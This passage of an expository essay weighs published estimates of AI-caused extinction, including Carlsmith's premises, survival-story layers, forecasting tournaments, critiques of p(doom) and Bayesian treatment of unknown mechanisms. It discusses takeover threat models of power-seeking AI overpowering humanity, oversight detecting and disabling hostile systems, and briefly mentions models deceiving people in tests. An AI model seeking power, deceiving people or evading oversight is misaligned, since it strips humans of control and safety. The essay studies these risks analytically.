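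*If Anyone Builds It* also says that its argument doesn't depend on this guess, which fits Yudkowsky's use of nanotechnology as a lower bound. Even before a superintelligence exists, researchers can learn more about how long the work would take. As AI systems take on smaller problems in chemistry and materials science, researchers can record how much of the time goes to thinking and how much to experiments that nobody can speed up.

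## Reading the published probability estimates

Chemists and biologists can sometimes tell us whether a mechanism is possible, but not how likely an AI is to use it successfully. Readers who want a number usually turn to published estimates of the risk from AI. Almost all of these give the chance of extinction, or of some wider catastrophe, by all routes together, with no separate figure for mechanisms such as poisoned air or hidden sterilisation.

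An overall estimate of extinction risk from AI is still useful as a ceiling on the probability of any single mechanism. Someone who accepts a 3% chance of extinction from AI can't consistently assign 5% to the poisoned-air mechanism. To learn more, a reader has to know how the estimate was made and how its author counted mechanisms that nobody has described. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews techniques ranging from opinion polls to fault trees and finds benefits and limitations in each.

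### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for the risk into six premises. The paper concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. He estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all so far |
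|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This leads to nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 0.40 | 0.05 |
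| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% the following year. He estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones held, which is some defence against the charge that a long multiplication like this commits the multiple-stage fallacy.

None of Carlsmith's premises specifies how an AI would overpower us. An exotic mechanism could matter mainly in the fifth premise, where the probability of 0.4 covers every way this might happen, including ways nobody has thought of. A reader who became convinced that molecular assemblers were impossible should perhaps lower the 0.4, but can't tell from Carlsmith's figures by how much. The outcome he estimates is also broader than extinction, because people could lose all power permanently and go on living.

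### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
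- Oversight: we reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which protect us unless the holes line up. Any one layer is enough for survival, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail. The table gives some of their examples, where each number is the chance that a layer works if the layers before it have failed.

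| Imagined reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The optimist's and the pessimist's results differ by a factor of 6,561, although their estimates for any single layer differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a probability between 0.05 and 0.25, and report a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

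Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is probably at least 5%, because every survival story faces a serious challenge. For example, a technical plateau has to hold despite the talent and money going into AI, and a ban needs the agreement of countries that are racing each other. Suppose there is an 80% chance that either a technical plateau or a ban saves us. To keep the total danger below 5%, alignment and oversight must then save us in more than 75% of the remaining cases. Cappelen and colleagues call that much confidence quite a strong attitude, but giving alignment and oversight an even chance each, which isn't especially optimistic, already yields 75%.

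This method multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for disaster, as Carlsmith's does, although it looks like the reverse of his. "The technical plateau fails" is close to his first premise, and "alignment fails" resembles his third and fourth. The difference is that Carlsmith's readers imagine steps towards ruin, while readers using this method imagine routes to safety. Support theory suggests that this could change their answers. The same reader may give a low probability to each step or route they have to defend.

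The layers differ from Soares's hurdles because one successful layer is enough to save us, whereas he thinks that failing at any one hurdle could be enough for ruin. If there are four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is about 6% if we need only one to succeed and about 94% if we need all four. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still reach very different estimates of the risk, so deciding which structure is right matters more than refining the numbers.

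In the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues say they won't compare how likely we are to be destroyed by weapons, a virus, gradual economic disempowerment or other means. The total therefore includes methods of killing us that they don't list, but it leaves out unlisted ways of surviving. They suggest adding a line for "other survival stories", but leave this to the reader. One candidate is that a hostile AI attacks but fails to kill everyone, which the RAND team thought likely in the case of nuclear war. The model mostly excludes this outcome because it defines an extremely powerful AI as one with the capabilities needed to threaten our survival. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%.

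Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, and they look ahead a few thousand years. A two-century ban would therefore fail their test.

### Ord's separate lines for the unforeseen

The philosopher Toby Ord did give unknown dangers a number of their own. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, from these and some smaller risks:

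| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share our goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

The third line is a catch-all, the probability Ord reserves for mechanisms that nobody has described. It equals his figure for engineered pandemics. The fourth line covers dangers that people have described but that don't get their own line, such as nanotechnology. Together the two lines come to about 1 in 19, or nearly a third of his total.

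Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes cases where a hostile AI kills everyone with a device that nobody had foreseen. The 1 in 30 is for something like a new technology that destroys us without any AI turning against us. Adding it to the AI estimate would count some futures twice, or count futures that have nothing to do with AI.

Ord intends these figures to be right only to an order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. Critics have called the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophe gave a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, but it also relied on subjective judgements. Ord's total includes collapses from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of literal extinction would be lower.

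### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

Survey respondents who were asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Those who were asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI gave a median of 10%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, as in the Istanbul experiment, so nobody saw both. Naming a cause seems to have raised the answers here too.

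The choice between mean and median also matters. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against such estimates, cites a mean of about 14% among AI researchers. That matches the mean for a third version of the question, which set a limit of 100 years and had a median of 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A newspaper could accurately report either "AI researchers see a 14% risk" or "the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk".

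AI Impacts' survey questions about the probability of disaster didn't cover how it would happen. Some respondents may have added up the methods they could think of, while others may have also allowed for ones they couldn't, and the results don't show who did which. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

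The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's research director says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier authors had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

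Between 80 and 100 experts took part, along with about 100 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-term political and economic questions. Participants first gave estimates alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had said. At each stage they could revise their estimates and had to explain them.

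| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |

For each individual risk, the experts are specialists in that risk. The two groups agreed closely about asteroids and other natural causes, where there is a physical record, but disagreed by a factor of about eight on AI. So the specialists weren't simply more pessimistic about every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either group's estimates.

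The tournament's organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they instead rewarded participants for persuading others, for predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say. Rewarding those guesses can encourage thought, but a group can predict its own members very well and still be wrong about the world.

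The experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, so the results don't settle which group was right about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which gives someone who thinks faster progress makes extinction more likely some reason to raise both groups' extinction estimates. But misjudging the speed of AI progress isn't the same as misjudging whether AI will kill us.

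The participants' explanations were mostly about how fast AI would advance, whether it would share human values, and whether people would choose to use it. Many extinction mechanisms depend on these conditions, so the 3% and 0.38% estimates are of little use for judging any particular one.

The dates and definitions also exclude some covert scenarios. If hidden sterilisation began today and worked perfectly, some of today's children would still be alive in 2100, so it wouldn't count as extinction by then. It would also take decades before 10% of humanity died within a five-year period. A forecaster could think it fairly likely that an AI would end humanity this way and still give very low probabilities for both questions.

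Dividing the experts' 3% estimate for extinction by their 12% estimate for catastrophe suggests that they expected about one AI catastrophe in four to end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures suggest about one in five. These ratios are rough, because a group's typical answers to two questions need not come from the same people, and a slow enough extinction could fall outside the five-year definition of catastrophe. But both are far higher than the one in fifty invented for the earlier example of a catastrophe that people might survive. Readers who found the RAND team's obstacles convincing may want to look for the forecasters' reasons for expecting extinction to follow catastrophe this often.

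### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts give a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The researchers asked the question in late spring 2026 and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A catastrophe at that threshold would kill more than 800 million people but leave over seven billion alive. The 2% therefore isn't an estimate of extinction, and multiplying it by one in four, the ratio from 2022, wouldn't reliably produce one.

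IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that seems to contradict that estimate. In the study, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. The study counted as a catastrophe anything that caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A bad enough cyberattack could therefore qualify through its financial losses without killing anyone. The two panels could agree completely about the future and still give figures that differ by a factor of thirty or more.

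IDM also says that the institute's earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was only the experts' estimate. IDM omits the superforecasters' estimate, which was about an eighth as high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models search for evidence each week and estimate the chances of various catastrophes. They also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, a question few human surveys ask. The best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. But they were presumably trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with human forecasters would be weak evidence that the humans were right.

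### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both are between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

A follow-up asked people from the same sample to give their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The researchers first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

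The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000, so a reported drop of six orders of magnitude (a factor of one million) is only slightly exaggerated. With the second method, the public judged extinction from AI to be a hundred times less likely than a particular person being killed by lightning.

The follow-up differed in both its examples and its answer format, so we can't say which mattered more. People answering in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest natural answer and write it down when they mean "hardly any chance". The "1 in X" format makes much smaller answers easy to write, and a list of examples that runs down to 1 in 10 million may encourage them. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind before they were asked, so neither answer is good evidence of what the public really believes.

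titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why questions about extinction are so vulnerable. Someone who has to guess the population of Tanzania knows that it is below 20 billion and above a few thousand, which limits how wrong the guess can be. A question about the chance of extinction from bioterrorism has no natural bounds of this kind. One in a hundred and one in a hundred million can both pass for "unlikely".

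The researchers didn't repeat the test on the experts or the superforecasters. People who have thought about a risk for years and use probabilities at work should be harder to sway, but even a shift a thousandth as large as the public's would divide their answers by 600 or more. Karger himself says we don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

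Readers can test their own credence by writing it as a percentage and as a fraction. Someone who is comfortable with "2%" but uncomfortable with "1 in 50" hasn't yet settled on a number. Readers can also compare their credence to something familiar with about the same probability, which for 2% could be drawing a particular card from a full pack.

### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have no sound way to produce these figures. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor write, you would ask to see the evidence. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A theory can sometimes supply a probability without past cases, but there is no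 such theory of superintelligent AI. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement, and stating it as a precise number can make it look like a measurement.

Estimates of the risk that a particle collider would cause a disaster differed by a factor of 500, even with the Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment as evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly worried about governments relying on these estimates. Unlike someone betting on a horse race, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecaster has none. They republished the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in the preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research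 Institute on its panel of AI experts and considers that work extremely valuable.

The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and argues that a p(doom) can't be wrong. It contrasts such estimates with one by John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. A 30% chance of extinction can't be checked this way, because both survival and disaster are compatible with it. The problem also applies to superforecasters, since they earned their reputations on short-term questions with many similar cases.

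The essay also uses the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument about reference classes, the groups of similar events from which we take a frequency. Extinction by AI could be classed as "new technology going wrong" or "species-level catastrophe". Each class leads to a different probability, and there is no principled way to choose between them. Calling the probability subjective doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone who thinks of probability as personal belief still has to compare the event with something.

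If an estimate gives a date, survival until then would favour the lower forecasts, so it is too strong to say that such estimates can't be wrong. But the correction is slow, and most of the people quoted in the press give no date. Survival would also be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.01% over one of 1%, because both forecasters expected to survive.

Even people who give estimates accept part of this criticism. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN in 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", although he has a range of his own. LeCun also calls any figure a wild guess, but he describes doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which limits the probability he could assign to it even without a number.

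### Whether decisions need a number

Karger replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that people who make decisions rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. A politician who calls for rules against extinction by AI assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, and one who ignores the subject assumes that it isn't. If both state their numbers, they can at least find out how far apart they are, whereas "high risk" might mean 2% to one and 80% to the other. Karger compares this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have kept since the 1960s.

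Comparing extinction forecasts with economic forecasts makes the extinction forecasts look more reliable than they are, because economists find out every year how wrong they were. But you can still make decisions using a rough probability. If you refuse to pay £20 a year to insure a £500 bicycle against theft, and you care only about the money, you are acting as if the chance of theft that year is below 4%. You don't need to know whether it is 1% or 3% to make that choice.

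A decision usually implies that a probability is above or below some threshold, and people can agree on the decision while disagreeing about the figure. The critics' alternatives work similarly. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. It recommends supporting several approaches at once, preferring cheap, reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harm. Even a cheap measure requires a judgement that the danger justifies it, but that judgement can often be rough.

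The reply is less successful against Narayanan and Kapoor. It shows that a person who must act can't avoid having some credence, but it doesn't show that a stranger's credence gives the rest of us a reason to act. A figure such as 10% can sincerely summarize what someone thinks and still be a poor justification for a costly law. Lawmakers should give more weight to the evidence about particular premises than to the overall estimate.

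### What to ask of a published figure

A reader can make sense of most headline figures by checking what outcome the figure covers, by what date, under what conditions, how it was produced, and how it accounts for unlisted routes to that outcome. The table gives this information for the main estimates, except for the conditions, which need more explanation.

| Estimate | Method | Outcome | Period | Unlisted methods of killing us |
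|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Six premises | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Inside the fifth premise |
| 0.01% to 66% | Four survival stories | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | Inside the total |
| 1 in 10 | Ord's judgement | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | Inside the AI line, not the line for unforeseen risks |
| 5% or 10% (medians) | Survey of AI researchers | Extinction or a similar loss of power | 100 years or no limit | Left to each respondent |
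| 3% or 0.38% | 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Left to each forecaster |
| 2% | 2026 expert panel | Death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2050 | Left to each forecaster |

Writers can change the outcome an estimate refers to when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Axios reports that he gave a probability of 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which could include disasters that most people survive.

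The time period an estimate covers is just as easy to overlook. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the next ten years, while Ord's 1 in 10 is for a century. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The risk probably won't stay constant, since people may solve the problem or build something worse, but the two figures are clearly not equivalent.

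One person's probability estimate can vary with the conditions assumed, even if their views stay the same. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%. If we assume that the AI systems he describes become possible by 2070, his other five numbers give 8%. If we also assume that people have strong reasons to use these systems and that safe ones are much harder to build, his last three numbers give 25%. A journalist could correctly attribute any of these figures to him, as long as any conditions were stated too. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also conditional, as the "if" in their book's title shows, so it shouldn't be listed beside an unconditional 5% as though both were estimates of the same thing.

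For an exotic mechanism, it matters most whether and how an estimate includes routes to extinction that it doesn't list. If it includes them without showing their share, a reader can use the total as an upper limit on the mechanism's probability but can't work out how much to subtract if the mechanism proves impossible. Adding an allowance for unknown methods to such a total would count them twice. An allowance is needed only when the total covers just the named methods.

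## Building an estimate that includes unknown mechanisms

The reader who imagined 1,000 futures allowed 25 of them for unlisted methods, with little basis for that number. Scientists have a similar difficulty, because the correct theory may be one nobody has thought of yet. The literature on that problem offers some guidance on how large a catch-all should be and when it should change.

### Why the catch-all is hard to measure

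Suppose a detective investigating a stolen necklace gives the butler a probability of 0.4, the cook 0.4, and someone she hasn't thought of 0.2. She then finds a large footprint. The butler would have left one like it with probability 0.8, and the cook with probability 0.1. To apply Bayes' rule, she also needs the probability that an unknown thief would have left it, which depends on who the thief is. The butler's probability rises to 0.84 if she guesses 0.1, but only to 0.62 if she guesses 0.8.

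The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls this the problem of the likelihood on the catch-all hypothesis. The problem also affects evidence about AI. If researchers find that models deceive people in tests, we can ask how probable that finding would be if an AI were going to kill everyone with a particular hidden poison. It is much harder to say how probable the finding would be if an AI were going to use a method nobody has described.

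The statistician G. A. Barnard raised a more basic difficulty in a 1962 discussion reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and he thought it was "just not true" that we can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The detective can avoid this problem by comparing only the suspects she has named. After the footprint, the butler is eight times as likely as the cook, whatever she assumes about an unknown thief. A reader can also judge that an engineered disease is much more likely than poisoned air to be the way an AI kills everyone, but that comparison doesn't give the probability that an AI kills everyone.

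Statisticians do have a method for estimating unseen cases when they have a sample. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases seen

If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and 12 species appear only once among them, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12/200, or 6%. The more species she has caught only once, the more she has probably missed.

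No human extinctions have happened, so the sample is empty and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Applying it to published extinction stories instead would estimate how inventive their writers are. If 60 mechanisms each appeared only once among 200 stories, the chance that the next story would contain a new one would be about 30%. But an AI wouldn't choose its methods by drawing from the same pool of stories, and most of the new mechanisms might not work.

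### What the history of science suggests

The philosopher Abner Shimony thought that experience could guide how much probability to give a catch-all, even without a formula. As Salmon explains, Shimony noticed that serious scientists' hypotheses sometimes succeed, so none of them should get a probability near zero. But the successful theory has often been one that nobody had thought of when scientists were choosing between its rivals. Shimony therefore recommended fairly low probabilities for the hypotheses already proposed and a fairly high one for the catch-all.

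Kyle Stanford made a fuller historical case in 2006, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, but nobody had thought of them. The same was true of the theories that replaced Descartes's and then Newton's. Stanford argues that this pattern is typical, so today's theories probably also have well-supported alternatives that nobody has thought of.

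The encyclopedia quotes Philip Kitcher's answer: "give us a rival explanation", and then scientists will consider whether it threatens their confidence. People who ask for a workable extinction mechanism make much the same demand. This is reasonable if someone wants to replace a particular theory, but it doesn't address Stanford's point, because nobody in Aristotle's time could have met the demand either.

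Other critics question whether the historical pattern applies to science now. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses the objection that individual scientists can overlook an alternative even if science as a whole does not, and he thinks two replies to it fail. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance of an unconceived rival depends on how scientists organise their work and how long they have known the theory. If a large and varied community has searched for decades without finding a rival, the catch-all should be smaller than it was when the search began.

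By this standard, the search for ways an AI could cause extinction has been short. Few people have worked on it, many of them have read the same books, and some who think they have found a dangerous method keep it secret. Finding nothing in such a search should shrink the catch-all only a little. It should shrink more if chemists, biologists and security specialists searched for a long time, could report their findings privately, and still found nothing.

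The history of science supports the claim that our list of mechanisms is incomplete, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the missing ones are. An undiscovered extinction mechanism has to meet more conditions than an undiscovered scientific theory, which only has to fit the evidence better than its rivals. The mechanism has to work on every human population, and an AI has to find it and be able to use it. Most of the methods we have examined don't meet these conditions, which is some reason to expect that many of those we haven't examined won't either.

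### Estimating what you can't describe

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask how people with limited awareness, who haven't thought of every possibility, can reason about the ones they have missed. They argue that people can sensibly use a subjective catch-all, which is an abstract description of the possibilities they suspect they have left out. A catch-all that covered every other way the world might be would make little sense, they argue, because nobody can grasp that whole set.

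We know the outcome of "a hostile AI kills everyone by a method that isn't on my list" and what has to come before it, but not the method. This makes it more specific than "something else happens", and lets us estimate it as a share of the futures in which such an AI exists.

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed, and its proponents admit that many side effects are unknown. A policymaker can still use past experience to judge these unknown effects. If the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly harmful, she may expect the same here. She might then reject geoengineering even if she would favour it based only on the outcomes she can list.

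The record of earlier technologies is good evidence that AI will bring surprises. Early industrialists, for example, didn't foresee that their factories would warm the planet. But none of those surprises has caused human extinction, so the record supports a large catch-all probability for unforeseen harm and a much smaller one for extinction.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule called Awareness Reflection. If you expect to become aware of more possibilities but otherwise to stay just as rational and well informed, your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

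Suppose a reader gives unlisted methods a 20% share and is about to hear a specialist describe some of them. Her current figure should equal the average of the figures she might hold after the lecture, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her 20% is consistent if she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 10% or 30%. If she expects 20% or 40% with equal probability, she should already be at 30%. Steele and Stefánsson show that someone who breaks this rule would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money.

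The rule doesn't apply to experiences that interfere with someone's reasoning, such as taking a mind-altering drug. A vivid extinction story could interfere in a milder way, since imagining an outcome can make people more confident in it without giving them any new information. So if your credence has risen after each of the last ten stories, and you expect the eleventh to raise it again, your current credence is wrong. Either you have been leaving too little room for unlisted methods, or the stories have raised your credence because they were vivid.

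When someone describes a new mechanism, its probability should usually come out of the catch-all for unlisted mechanisms. If a reader had 20% in the catch-all and gives the new mechanism 3%, she has 17% left for the rest, and her total stays the same. Steele and Stefánsson don't think rationality always requires this, because a discovery can reveal that the catch-all's original probability was too low.

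### An estimate with invented numbers

The next estimate uses made-up numbers to show how the parts fit together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hostile AI far superior to us operates without effective constraints. The table divides the futures in which this happens by how they end. Each future counts only once, under whatever method the AI actually uses.

| Outcome if such an AI exists | Share of those futures | Probability overall |
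|---|---|---|
| Extinction by familiar means, such as disease or war | 30% | 1.5% |
| Extinction by the named exotic mechanism | 2% | 0.1% |
| Extinction by means that nobody has listed | 20% | 1.0% |
| No extinction | 48% | 2.4% |

The chance of extinction is 52% if such an AI exists, and 0.05 × 0.52 = 2.6% overall. This estimate leaves out extinction other than through such an AI, for example from people using AI as a weapon.

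The catch-all contributes ten times as much as the named exotic mechanism. If its share were 5% instead of 20%, the total would be about 1.9%, and if it were 50%, the total would be 4.1%. The total can't exceed 5%, however large the allowance for unlisted methods, because they all depend on the hostile AI.

A defender of the superior-opponent argument would probably object that 52% is too low for an AI that is hostile, far superior and unconstrained. At 90%, the total would be 4.5%.

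### Refuting the exotic mechanism

Now suppose a chemist shows that the exotic mechanism can't work. The effect on the total depends on what else the mechanism was supporting.

| Assumption about the refutation | Chance of extinction if such an AI exists | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism's 2% share vanishes | 50% | 2.5% |
| The AI switches to another route | 52% | 2.6% |
| The story was the main reason for the catch-all, which halves | 40% | 2.0% |

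If the AI had no other method that worked in those futures, the mechanism's share is removed from the total. This lowers the total by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the mechanism accounted for little of it.

If one method were ruled out, an AI with several workable methods would use another, and the chance of extinction would stay the same. Defenders of a speculative mechanism who rely on the superior-opponent argument should expect this. But if the AI would succeed without that mechanism, the mechanism adds nothing to the total probability, and they shouldn't present it as an extra reason for alarm.

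The refutation matters more if the reader had inferred from the story that many such methods must exist. When the story fails, she halves the catch-all from 20% to 10%, and the total falls by more than a fifth. An existence proof can therefore affect her estimate even though its own mechanism gets a tiny share. How much she cuts the catch-all should depend on how many other methods are likely to share the flaw.

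A reader who had expected the refutation can't react this strongly to it. Her credence before the chemist reports should be the average of what it would be after each possible result. If a refutation would take her to 2.0%, and the opposite result could take her no higher than 5%, the probability *p* that she gave to a refutation has to satisfy:

2.6% ≤ *p* × 2.0% + (1 − *p*) × 5%

So *p* can be at most 0.8. Someone who was already 95% sure that the mechanism wouldn't work should barely lower her total when she learns that it doesn't. Her total can fall further if she realises that she had given the mechanism too much weight, because the correction can be as large as her mistake.

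Some refutations also affect the 5% chance of an unconstrained AI. If the mechanism fails because monitoring would catch an AI preparing it, and would probably catch preparations for other attacks too, the reader might lower that chance to 4%. Even if the chance of extinction given such an AI stayed at 52%, the total would fall to about 2.1%, nearly as low as when the reader halves the catch-all.

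### The chance that an argument is wrong

Sceptics sometimes give an exotic mechanism a probability as low as one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why readers shouldn't take such a figure at face value, even from an expert. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

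P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. You think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a probability of one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion to your estimate. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

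Assuming one chance in 1,000 of a serious error is fairly generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, even though staff have strong reasons to get them right.

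To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Any of the three can fail:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that couldn't include radioactivity because nobody had discovered it.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
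- A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 after one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A safety argument for RHIC, a particle collider, is a closer example. It put the risk below 2 in a billion per year but needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this, the estimated risk was still tiny.

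*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When a calculated probability is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is mistaken, so the exact figure should make almost no difference to what a listener believes.

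A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, because both would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same theory help much less, because one discovery could refute both.

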